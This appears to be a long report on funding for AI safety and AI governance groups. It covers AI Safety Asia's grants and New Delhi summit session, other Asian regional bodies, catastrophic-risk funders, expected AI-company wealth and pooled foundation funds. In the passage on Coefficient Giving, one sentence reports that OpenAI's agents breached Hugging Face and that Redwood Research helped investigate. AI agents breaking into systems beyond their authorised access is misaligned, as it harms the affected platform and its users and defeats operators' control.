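Governments' welcome for large technology companies is awkward for civil society, because a small non-profit that advises a ministry may be competing with a company that offers advice, training and software together. Malaysia, for example, brought in Google to help develop policy recommendations on secure AI. Chua and colleagues think such partnerships can speed up useful work, but they also call for safeguards against companies shaping the rules in their own interest.

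Two other researchers in the region, Yeoh and Tan (2025), also argue in *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* that cooperation is necessary, because AI risks cross borders and governments elsewhere are turning from safety to faster development. Tan had spoken at AISA's roundtable on Malaysia. Governments are also building their own channel for cooperation. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described an ASEAN AI Safety Network at a 2026 panel. If the network becomes a working institution, AISA will have a clearer place to take its advice but less reason to act as the region's convener.

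### What is known about AISA's money

Two grants to AISA are public. The first came from Luminate, a foundation set up by eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* records a commitment of $110,000 in 2025 for a 12-month project. The recipient is the DotAsia Foundation, and the agreement's title names AISA. Luminate files the grant under "Information Ecosystems", which suggests more interest in misinformation and the media than in loss of control over AI.

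AISA raised the second sum on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations in public. In AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, it asked for at least $60,000 for a session at the summit and the work that would follow. The minimum budget had three lines:

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | $30,000 | 50% |
| Programme activities | $27,500 | 46% |
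| Overheads and administration | $2,500 | 4% |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | **100%** |

This money would pay for the session, two or three private follow-up calls with interested governments or institutions, and a confidential two-to-four-page memo for attendees. For about $100,000, AISA would also help run a reception for senior officials. The Canadian High Commission had agreed to cover the venue, so the extra $40,000 was for staff time and travel.

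JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund offered the full $100,000. Applications like this can bring in money quickly, but only for one event at a time. The 4% budgeted for overhead also leaves little for accounting, legal advice or running costs between projects, so AISA probably had other money to cover these.

AISA has no publicly known annual accounts or full list of donors, and the public record doesn't show who paid for the six roundtables, the fellowship or the chief executive's salary. It also doesn't show how much, if anything, the DotAsia Foundation kept for administering Luminate's grant. The two known grants may be most of AISA's income or only a small part of it.

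### The summit session on AI crises

The session was a closed 55-minute meeting in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, part of the India AI Impact Summit's official programme. Participants discussed how governments should respond when an AI incident crosses borders. AISA's partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

AISA had told donors this would be a "ministerial-level" session and listed Indonesia's deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, as a confirmed speaker. Neither the registration form (AI Safety Asia, *AI Crisis Diplomacy*) nor the press release issued afterwards (AI Safety Asia, 2026) lists Patria as a speaker, and the release names no serving minister. The speakers included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, and Azizjon Azimi, who chairs Tajikistan's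 AI council. This was still a strong panel for a young organisation. Lee had also spoken at AISA's Singapore roundtable in 2024, which suggests AISA can maintain a relationship with a senior official.

The participants discussed three possible crises. In one, a deepfake damages relations between two countries before anyone can show that it is fake. In another, an AI-assisted cyberattack spreads from country to country. In the third, an autonomous system running on computers in one country controls infrastructure in a second and causes harm in a third. According to AISA's summary, governments already know how to cooperate in emergencies, as they have in pandemics and cyberattacks, but they lack direct contact between the people in each country who can assess an AI system.

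In a video speech, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed creating that contact through a regional AI crisis liaison network, or "a technical hotline for the algorithmic age". Tang would build it on two existing networks of cybersecurity incident response teams, FIRST, which is global, and APCERT, which covers the Asia-Pacific. These networks could take on AI incidents themselves, bring in AI specialists or connect to new liaison offices.

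In the deepfake case, a liaison officer in the first country would call a known counterpart in the second. They would compare technical evidence and could tell their ministers that the video was false before either government responded publicly. Tang argued that this requires technical trust but not political alignment. That matters particularly to Taiwan, which has no formal diplomatic relations with most governments in the region.

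Tang's speech did not name a host, a budget or the kinds of incident that would justify a call. A harder problem is that governments may lack the information they need to exchange. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) also recommends back-channels and networks of experts, but says that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A hotline between governments would work well for a deepfake that anyone can examine, but for a fault inside a commercial model it would also need a contact at the developer and probably an agreement on what the developer must share.

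AISA's proposal set a target of three or four projects designed with governments or institutions, at least one of them supported by a senior decision-maker. None appears in the March release. On the evening after the session, AISA co-hosted the reception for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other hosts of the reception, held at the Canadian High Commission, included the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

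The same release states that AISA has "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024, but does not define "engaged". The roundtables alone had more than 1,000 participants, some of them students. If AISA counts everyone who listened to a panel, the figure measures the size of its audience. It would mean much more if it counted only people who had completed the fellowship or worked with AISA on a policy.

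### Other ways to build a regional body

The Asia AI4D Observatory's funding is longer-term and more secure than AISA's known grants. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes a three-year project that began in February 2026 with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office. LIRNEasia, the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia lead the project. The announcement doesn't give the size of the grant.

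The observatory's plan uses the longer term to put research first. In the first year, its researchers compare countries' progress and study what each has in areas such as data, computing power, skills and regulation. They move on to training, advice and meetings with policymakers mainly in the second and third years, when they will have findings to present. AISA, by contrast, had to win support for a summit session only days before it took place.

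Development agencies usually want a project to fit an existing programme. The observatory belongs to AI4D, a five-year partnership between the Canadian and British agencies that covers Africa and Asia. Its plan gives particular attention to women, disabled people, Indigenous communities and the environment. It includes safety in its definition of responsible AI but does not single out catastrophic risk. A group concerned mainly with loss of control would have trouble fitting this programme, and a Latin American group would be outside the regions it covers.

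FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does technical safety research, chose to open a branch in Singapore. Its press release, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, appeared on the website of the Economic Development Board, the state agency that attracts foreign investment. The Chinese version, *FAR.AI 在新加坡设立首个国际办事处* (2026), dates the announcement to 30 July and calls the office FAR.AI's first physical base outside the United States. A branch starts with an established reputation and experienced researchers, but its leadership and most of its history are elsewhere, so it has less claim than a local organisation to represent the region's concerns.

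The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a local organisation in the same city. The Business Times' *Miro Plueckebaum* lists a September 2026 article in which the hub's founder argues that AI development can be paced and asks how Singapore could contribute. The hub can concentrate on one government with considerable expertise, which is simpler than dealing with eleven, as AISA does. However, any influence the hub has beyond Singapore depends on that government's standing abroad.

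AI Safety Hong Kong built an audience before it had any funding. It announced itself in April 2026 with *Preparing for AGI* (2026), an invitation to its first webinar. Six months later it reported webinars with more than 50 people attending live, reading groups of 20 to 25, and over 400 newsletter subscribers. Its volunteers had paid the costs themselves and were asking for $20,000 to continue for a year, $60,000 to expand and incorporate fully, or $85,000 to do both and hold a conference.

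The group hopes to connect Western AI safety researchers with the Chinese AI industry. It acknowledges that its volunteers have full-time jobs, that the people it trains may leave for posts abroad, and that it could remain a small English-speaking circle with little reach into mainland China. The $60,000 plan includes translation into Chinese, but the minimum plan does not.

A regional body can also be based at a university. The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Hub is developing into a centre for research and meetings at the University of Hong Kong, focused on Asia and the wider Global South. AISA's chief strategy officer, Alejandro Reyes, also teaches there, which may make it easier for the two organisations to cooperate than to compete.

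| Body | Base | Who pays | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Asia | Manila or Hong Kong | Luminate and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; others undisclosed | Meetings, policy research and training |
| Asia AI4D Observatory | Several organisations in a network | Canadian and British public money | Comparison of countries, then policy advice |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Singapore | Not publicly known | Work centred on one country |
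| AI Safety Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Its volunteers, as of October 2026 | Courses, reading groups and webinars |
| FAR.AI's Singapore office | Singapore, with its parent in the US | FAR.AI | Technical research |

AISA's approach may be harder to copy for bodies in other regions, such as the ILINA Program, which supports African AI safety researchers, and ILDA in Latin America. AISA can address its advice to ASEAN, which already has a working group on AI. Chua and colleagues point out that the nearest African equivalent, the Africa AI Council, dates only from 2025 and has no clear public agenda or formal ties to the African Union. An African organisation may therefore have to approach governments one at a time.

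### Local voice and foreign money

Supporters of regional bodies argue that these organisations know local conditions and languages and can reach officials whom outsiders cannot. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*, add that global discussions of AI governance continue to exclude Southeast Asian countries, even though the region is developing its own frameworks and technical methods. Kraprayoon was another of AISA's panellists.

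Language is a strong technical argument for regional AI safety work. Khmer, Lao and Burmese have relatively little digital text, which makes it harder to build AI systems that work well in them. A tester who knows only English cannot tell whether a model gives dangerous advice in Khmer or repeats a religious slur that only local people would recognise. But regional non-profits aren't the only organisations that can supply this knowledge. Singapore's government organised its own regional exercise in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from advanced models.

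AISA's roundtables gave Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore a session each, while Laos and Brunei shared one with Vietnam, and Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste shared another. The stated reason for this grouping was how developed each country's policies were. But a regional body should be most useful where governments have the least expertise, and the grouping gave the countries with the greatest need the least time.

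The main objection to regional bodies is that foreign donors may set their agenda. Donors can do this without giving orders, because organisations learn to propose what gets funded. Officials may then hear about a risk because a foundation on another continent cares about it, and assume they are hearing their own region's view.

AISA's record gives this objection some support. Its audience favoured attention to societal risks, but AISA entered RAISE SEA at the Paris Peace Forum as a way to mitigate catastrophic risks, and filed its summit proposal on Manifund under "Global catastrophic risks". In its report, AISA also asks ASEAN to take up catastrophic risk, which ASEAN's own plan doesn't cover. AISA co-published the report, which called for more Southeast Asian influence, with an institution in Washington.

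Other evidence suggests that donors did not dictate AISA's choice of subjects. The report tells governments to build basic capacity first and ranks catastrophic risk as less urgent, which donors concerned with catastrophe would be unlikely to request. The summit session dealt with deepfakes, cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, all of which officials already worry about. AISA's two known donors also have different interests, and both grants came after the roundtables had begun. ASEAN's plan left out a serious risk, so raising it may have been what an independent adviser should do. The funders of AISA's first year are not known, so it is impossible to tell how far money shaped its choice of subjects.

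Organisations can take on an outside agenda through ideas and careers as easily as through grants, so refusing foreign money would not remove outside influence altogether. AI Safety Hong Kong had no donors when it planned its introductory course, but it based the course on the curriculum of BlueDot, a British training organisation, and added readings on China and the region. Its managing team includes the head of Effective Altruism Hong Kong.

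The alternatives have similar problems. A regional body that took money from local governments would find it harder to criticise them, and local technology companies have their own interests in regulation. Even ASEAN relies on outside support. Chua and colleagues suggest paying for their proposed taskforce with Japanese and European Union funds.

A founder can still reduce donors' influence by settling priorities before asking for money. AISA could, for example, repeat its poll in each country, publish the results and show how its next projects follow from them. If it then turned down a grant that did not fit, or told a donor that officials in Laos wanted help with a privacy law more than a workshop on superintelligence, it would have good evidence that people in the region set its agenda. Others could check that claim if AISA also published a full list of its donors.

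## Raising money from catastrophic-risk funders and AI wealth

Groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk get most of their money from a few specialist funders, and more than half of it from one, Coefficient Giving. Fortunes made at AI companies could soon lead to far larger donations. But in December 2026 most of that wealth was still in shares, and the main pledges did not name AI safety groups as recipients.

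### What each funder looks for

The funders differ in who decides on grants and how much they usually give. The medians in the table are approximate and come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety grants, lists the Long-Term Future Fund as open to applications at any time. The amount for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is what the small non-profit behind that directory receives from the fund each year.

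| Funder | Who decides | When to apply | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Programme staff | During a call for proposals, or by invitation | Median $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Donors, guided by outside recommenders | In set rounds | About $100,000 a year in one case |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund managers | At any time | Median $25,000 |
| Manifund | Individual donors | At any time | The applicant names a sum |

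**Coefficient Giving**, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its programme officers each cover a field such as AI policy and look for organisations to support. The foundation also publishes calls for proposals on set topics. Applicants usually send a short expression of interest first, and staff ask the promising ones for a full proposal and budget.

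Staff choose causes by asking how much is at stake, how little others are spending and how far extra money would help. They accept that many grants will fail, as long as a few succeed on a large scale. An applicant therefore has to identify a large risk, explain why others are neglecting it and show what the grant would change. A regional body could argue, for example, that few officials in its region could assess a serious AI incident and that no other donor pays to train them. A general promise to raise awareness of responsible AI would be a much weaker case.

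The foundation's largest grants go to organisations with a track record. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

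**The Survival and Flourishing Fund** distributes money, most of it from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, using a method called the S-process. Several recommenders read the applications, and each estimates how valuable the first dollars of a grant to each organisation would be and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. Software then simulates the resulting grants, and the recommenders discuss them and revise their estimates before the donors set the final amounts.

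Suppose two recommenders, A and B, each control $100,000, and three organisations each want $100,000. The recommenders give these scores:

| Organisation | A's score | B's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The simulation spends each recommender's share on whatever that recommender values most, so A's money goes to the first organisation and B's to the second. A committee that ranked applicants by average score would have funded the second and third. If the donors trusted B more and gave B control of $150,000 and A control of $50,000, the first and third organisations would get $50,000 each and the second would get $100,000.

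An applicant to SFF therefore does better with one strongly convinced recommender than with mild approval from all of them. This helps unusual projects, but it makes results hard to predict because the recommenders change between rounds. The application should also explain what the organisation would do with a small, medium or large grant, because recommenders have to estimate the value of each extra dollar. A modest grant can be enough to run a small organisation with the help of volunteers. The non-profit behind the funding directory, for example, uses its $100,000 to pay one full-time and one part-time salary and costs such as website hosting, and volunteers do the rest of the work.

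**The Long-Term Future Fund** supports individuals and small projects and has a relatively simple application. According to Longterm Wiki, it accepted 19.3% of applications in 2023 and has given $20 million since 2017, about half of it to AI safety. A typical grant would pay for a pilot course or a few months of one person's research but would not sustain an organisation. A founder can use the grant to produce the first results that a larger funder will want to see.

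Manifund, where AISA raised the money for its summit session, lets anyone fund or question a proposal. It also gives some people, called regrantors, a pool of money to direct as they choose, so one person's approval can be enough. The grassroots group Humans in Control asked on Manifund for money for a student programme. It promised to spend the grant only on education and advocacy that a 501(c)(3) may carry out, and to measure success partly by the growth of the movement. Officials can read these proposals too, including anything a regional body writes about how little a ministry knows about AI.

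None of these four funders is set up mainly for regional work. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures ran a call for proposals that was a better fit, described in Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. They expected to distribute about $10 million to researchers, writers, builders and conveners, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first form was meant to take less than an hour. The call closed on 23 October, and the two organisations promised final decisions within eight weeks, so the last are due by about 18 December.

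Applicants had to show how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, for instance by using their place in the chip supply chain or by acting as independent evaluators. Astralis Foundation gave Singapore, Japan and South Korea as examples. A project in Singapore could make this case fairly easily, but one in Laos or Cambodia would struggle because the call depends on a country having some bargaining power.

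Schmidt Sciences is another option for technical groups. The *Funding* directory lists it as offering up to $5 million for research on understanding and controlling frontier AI. That round closed in May 2026, and an organisation that mainly trains officials or holds meetings would not have qualified.

### How much depends on one funder

In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture and a critic of the AI safety field, published "Nearly $3 Billion", a map of the field's funding. It attributes $2.034 billion of a $2.879 billion total, or 71%, to Coefficient Giving. The total includes projections as well as past grants, so it is not the amount that organisations have received.

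In an earlier account, Weiss-Blatt traced a much lower total, more than $1 billion, to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used the research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The two totals are less than a year apart, so projections and a wider count probably explain more of the increase than new grants do.

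Grant records also give a lower figure than Weiss-Blatt's $2.034 billion. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* counts $336 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving since 2014, out of more than $4 billion for all causes. It estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024. At that rate, Coefficient Giving would need another 34 years to reach Weiss-Blatt's figure.

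The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the foundation now makes much larger grants, such as the one to Redwood, and the wiki may miss recent grants or define AI safety more narrowly. Coefficient Giving and SFF both publish their awards, so readers can add them up for a firm total. Manifund's *Trace* makes this easier by collecting AI safety grants from public sources in one database.

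The two counts agree much more closely on the foundation's share than on its spending. The wiki puts it at about 60% of external funding for AI safety. Suppose Coefficient Giving halved its giving and every other funder carried on as before:

| | Weiss-Blatt's map | Longterm Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's share before the cut | 71% | About 60% |
| Fall in the total | 35% | About 30% |
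| Extra giving needed from all other funders to fill the gap | 120% | About 75% |

By Weiss-Blatt's figures, the total would fall by $1.017 billion, to $1.862 billion. The dollar amounts are unreliable because they include projections, but the field would lose about a third of its money by either count. To replace it, the other funders would have to give nearly twice or more than twice as much, depending on the count.

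The cut would affect some groups more than others. A group that gets 80% of its budget from Coefficient Giving could lose 40% of its income. A group with no grant from the foundation would lose nothing at first but would soon face more competition for money from SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. Boards should know how many months they could operate if their largest grant ended, whether or not they think such money affects a group's judgement.

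### The money expected from AI companies

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He puts that at four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. Stan explains that the figure is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Berger's projection covers giving to every cause. If 1% went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, eight times the wiki's estimate of Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2024. However, donors who made their money in AI may prefer other causes. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that a popular technology podcast prompted $40 million in gifts to improve the lives of farmed animals.

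By early December 2026, the main sources of this money had reached different stages:

| Source | Size | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, or $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion | Pledged in October; the company controls the fund |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity | Personal pledges |
| Anthropic's staff | Individual gifts, with a 3:1 match for early hires | About half of employees take part in donation matching |
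| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, valued at about $130 billion in 2025 | The foundation holds the stake |
| Berger's projection | About $40 billion a year for all causes | A forecast, with only Anthropic's listing clearly complete |

Anthropic listed on 19 November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its pledges will dedicate about a fifth of its shares to public benefit. At the listing valuation, a fifth would be worth $300 billion, but the donors could take decades to sell the shares and give the money away.

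Anthropic can decide when the Public Benefit Fund pays out money, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. A US private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year ($3.75 billion on assets of $75 billion) and file public tax returns, but a limited liability company does not have to do either. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work, but Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that such transparency is voluntary and that decisions stay with the company.

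The fund may also give little to outside AI safety groups. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep much of its AI safety research inside the company and has suggested the effects of AI on jobs as one use for the fund. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. An advocacy non-profit that works mainly on legislation cannot count on a grant, though a research institute that studies workers displaced by AI might reasonably hope for one.

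Gifts from individual employees are more likely to reach small AI safety groups because each donor can choose a recipient without a company-wide decision. Under the matching programme for early hires, an employee who gave $1 million could direct $4 million in total. Many Anthropic employees also have ties to effective altruism. But fundraising would depend on personal contact, and a group in Manila or Nairobi would have fewer chances to meet these donors than one in San Francisco.

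The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and appoints its board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation's stake was worth more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, and OpenAI said the foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", or protection against harm from AI. In principle, this makes it a more natural prospect for safety groups than Anthropic's fund. But most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. OpenAI was still planning to go public in September, and in mid-November it was reportedly raising $11 billion (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026, *Nvidia drops 30%, Anthropic IPO could raise $61B, OpenAI reportedly raises $11B*).

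### What the fall in AI shares means for donors

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Anthropic listed during the sell-off at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed in October. The Public Benefit Fund's 5% was therefore worth $75 billion instead of $100 billion. The sell-off may not explain the whole difference, since the $2 trillion was only a hope.

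Anthropic and its founders pledged a share of their equity rather than a fixed sum, so the fall has reduced the value of the pledges without cancelling any of them. It may also delay gifts if donors wait for prices to recover. Some delay was already likely, because staff of a newly listed company usually cannot sell their shares for about six months. If Anthropic's terms are typical, many employees will have little new cash to give before mid-May 2027.

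A deeper crash would also affect the older funders. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen collected comments from about five people who know the field. One of them reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would personally have guessed higher. An 80% fall from the listing valuation would leave the Public Benefit Fund's stake worth $15 billion.

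Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, a group's gifts from Anthropic employees and its grant from Coefficient Giving could fall at the same time. Money from a government agency or a foundation with older investments would protect the group better, although a stock market crash could hurt these sources too.

One of Chen's commenters suggests that a crash might matter less than it seems, because AI safety money would be worth much less if AI had slowed down. This could be true for a group preparing for superintelligence in the next few years. It is much less convincing for a regional body that teaches officials about AI systems already in use, because hospitals and ministries would still have those systems after a fall in share prices.

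The effective altruism movement has lost an expected fortune before, when FTX collapsed and Bankman-Fried lost the cryptocurrency wealth he had promised to give away (Dina, 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*). The comparison is imperfect because the present pledges come from companies with real products and large revenues. Still, an organisation that hires permanent staff before a pledge becomes a signed grant risks never receiving the money.

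### Grassroots groups and the shortage of money

Grassroots groups try to organise the public through local chapters, protests and letters to politicians. Vael Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that these groups, whether charities or advocacy non-profits, have received very little funding compared with other parts of AI safety. Gates adds that more money would be useful within weeks, not months, because the time available to slow AI development is probably short. Lack of money can also make leaders too cautious to take opportunities.

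The article is best read as a well-informed appeal for funds. Gates is an interested party, having founded Humans in Control in January 2026 and led it until August. The group combines a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4) and wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 US election. Most of the organisations in the article wrote their own summaries, and nobody independently checked the claims.

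The known budgets support the claim that these groups are small. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent systems until people know how to control them, said that funding was its bottleneck and that its money would last until October 2026. The first funding scenario in an earlier PauseAI roadmap was €200,000, less than a hundredth of Redwood's grant. The roadmap's activities include letter-writing workshops, alliances with parents' groups and unions, and short videos, all of which cost far less than technical research.

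To judge whether a group with a small budget needs more money, funders would have to compare the effect of another $100,000 on public organising with its effect elsewhere, and nobody has measured that well. Gates also acknowledges that both grassroots work and turning money into results take time. An emergency grant could save a group from closing, but it would not build a network of experienced volunteers in a few weeks.

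Funders have given few public reasons for holding back, and the clearest account is second-hand. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), garrison describes a fear that partisan organisations will polarise the issue and that their funders will alienate the other party. garrison disagrees, arguing that a popular policy does not become less popular when a partisan politician adopts it, and gives examples including President Trump's retreat on tariffs after intense criticism from political opponents.

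That example shows that partisan pressure can change an unpopular policy, but not that a donor can fund such pressure safely. A foundation that supports research, training and private advice to officials has more to lose from a political fight than a group that only campaigns, especially while the US government is asking for more disclosure about non-profits' money. But garrison also supports funding right-wing groups concerned about AI risk, and a donor who did both would be harder to portray as partisan.

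The tax rules on gifts to 501(c)(4) groups and on lobbying by private foundations may also contribute to the shortage, but they do not explain it among 501(c)(3) groups. However, some specialist funders have given money: SFF and the Future of Life Institute have both funded PauseAI's US branch.

Grassroots groups could seek donations from AI company employees, who can decide faster than a foundation and need not worry about its other programmes. But some of these groups want to stop the work that those employees do, which will put off many potential donors. Even employees who are willing to give may have to wait until May to sell their shares, nearly six months after Gates asked for money to arrive within weeks.

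## Raising money from public-interest foundations and pooled funds

Public-interest organisations rely heavily on foundations that work on democracy, human rights and social justice. These foundations make many of their AI grants separately, but some also contribute to pooled funds, which award grants through a joint process. Examples include Humanity AI in the United States and the European AI & Society Fund.

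### How a pooled fund works

In a pooled fund, member foundations pay into an account that a host organisation manages. They agree on a strategy, and a small staff runs the calls for applications and looks after the grants. Each member also keeps its own grant programme, so joining the fund commits only part of its money.

Every member of the European AI & Society Fund sits on its steering committee, according to the fund. The Network of European Foundations (NEF) hosts the fund, and NEF's *State of Play* (2026) names Luminate and Stiftung Mercator as the committee's co-chairs. Humanity AI, a sponsored project of Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, does not explain in its announcements how its members choose grantees, so applicants may need to ask.

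If ten foundations each pay in €300,000 a year, each gets a say over €3 million of grants and shares a specialist staff, but none can approve a project alone. Some pools also set a minimum contribution. Civitates, a fund for European democracy that NEF also hosts, now asks for at least €100,000 a year. Smaller contributions still make up 18% of its budget, but its new rules allow only 5%, so it has to persuade some members to pay more without losing them.

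For the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), a researcher interviewed 11 foundations that had not joined the fund. The fund's main attraction for them was information and exchange, including its staff's expertise and access to countries they could not easily reach themselves. The fund concluded that a pooled fund has to add something to a member's own programme and usually doesn't replace it.

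An applicant can reach many foundations through one pool, including some that accept applications only by invitation. But a pool may not be independent of a grantee's other funding. In 2023, two-thirds of the European fund's grantees also received money directly from at least one of the fund's members. If such a member lost interest in AI, a grantee could lose its direct grant and the pool could shrink too.

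### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations announced Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. They are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and Siegel Family Endowment.

Only part of the $500 million goes through the pool. The MacArthur Foundation explained at the launch that members also make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, in one or more of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The announcements do not include the split between pooled and aligned money, so an applicant can't tell how much is open to a joint application.

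The first pooled grants came on 12 May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that 12 organisations shared $8 million and that the other $10 million was for a later open call. Some accounts incorrectly give nine grantees.

| Part of the May 2026 announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten grants of $500,000 | $5 million |
| AI Civics, a programme on how communities can influence AI | $3 million |
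| Open call, with recipients still to be chosen | $10 million |
| **Total** | **$18 million** |

The research institute Data & Society leads AI Civics with the Digital Public Library of America, and counting both partners probably raises the total from ten to 12. The lower number seems to come from incomplete lists. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names nine of the ten $500,000 grantees, omitting the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, and Omidyar Network's 2026 announcement of the same title names only seven. Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* confirms the total of 12.

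The $8 million was 1.6% of the sum promised over five years. Members also made their own grants, which may be worth more to an established organisation than a grant from the pool. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight aligned grants of $500,000 to $2 million. The AI Now Institute received $2 million from MacArthur for work on national security and AI, four times its grant from the pool. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists who report on AI, received $1 million from MacArthur and $500,000 from the pool.

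The open call, originally due in the summer, ran from 10 September to 21 October 2026, according to Humanity AI (2026). Humanity AI had apparently not announced any awards by early December.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offered grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The total budget could fund ten grants of $1 million or 133 of $75,000, and Humanity AI did not decide in advance how to divide it between large and small grants. The lead organisation had to be a 501(c)(3), though an individual could apply through a fiscal sponsor. Humanity AI would pay grants upfront where feasible, which helps small groups without savings.

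The call covered only three of the five areas: education; labour and the economy; and humanities, arts and culture. Projects had to be "community-led", meaning that the people most affected by AI set the goals and drive the work. The call excluded projects that mainly did research, taught people to use AI tools or promoted particular tools. For example, a union could apply for money to negotiate limits on workplace surveillance, but a think tank could not apply for money only to study it.

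### The European AI & Society Fund

Seven foundations started the European fund in September 2020 as the European AI Fund, according to Research Professional News' *Fund offering capacity-building support to help smaller organisations work on artificial intelligence*. The King Baudouin Foundation, a member of the fund, says one of the early rounds gave €1.55 million to 16 organisations for 12 to 18 months. The 16 included EDRi, the consumer group ANEC, the European Network Against Racism and the legal campaign group Foxglove. All four also have grants for 2026 and 2027, so the fund can support an organisation for years through short grants.

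By 2023 the fund had 14 member foundations and was supporting 30 organisations. It now has 18 members. Since 2020 it has supported more than 60 organisations in 27 countries, with grants totalling €13.6 million, less than half of what Redwood Research received in a single grant from Coefficient Giving.

NEF reports that members contributed €10.5 million to the fund and that the fund distributed €13.6 million, which are hard to reconcile. An older version of the fund's website gives €10.5 million as the amount it had awarded in grants, so NEF probably reused an outdated figure and mislabelled it.

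In mid-2024, the European AI & Society Fund set out to raise another €10 million. Its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it did so within 18 months, with the last €1 million coming from the Dutch lottery funder Postcode Loterij. The fund's budget for 2026 is €3.5 million, and at that rate the new money would last a little under three years. Humanity AI's $500 million is far larger, but it includes grants that members make themselves, while the European figure counts only pooled money. The Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations belong to both, so a change of priorities at one of them could affect public-interest bodies on two continents.

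The 2023 review remains the best account of how these bodies pay for their work, and the European AI & Society Fund's publications from 2024 to mid-2026 include no newer one. Grantees named 41 foundations that supported them but depended heavily on Open Society Foundations, the Robert Bosch foundation and Luminate. Only one grantee reported taking corporate donations. The figures came from a voluntary survey of groups that already had the fund's support, so they probably understate how hard it is for newcomers to raise money.

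Location also affected fundraising. German groups had many foundations to approach, while groups in Spain and Poland struggled, partly because they published mostly in their own languages and foreign funders did not know them. European Union grants were an alternative, but one programme had a minimum of €75,000 and required so much paperwork that some grantees did not apply.

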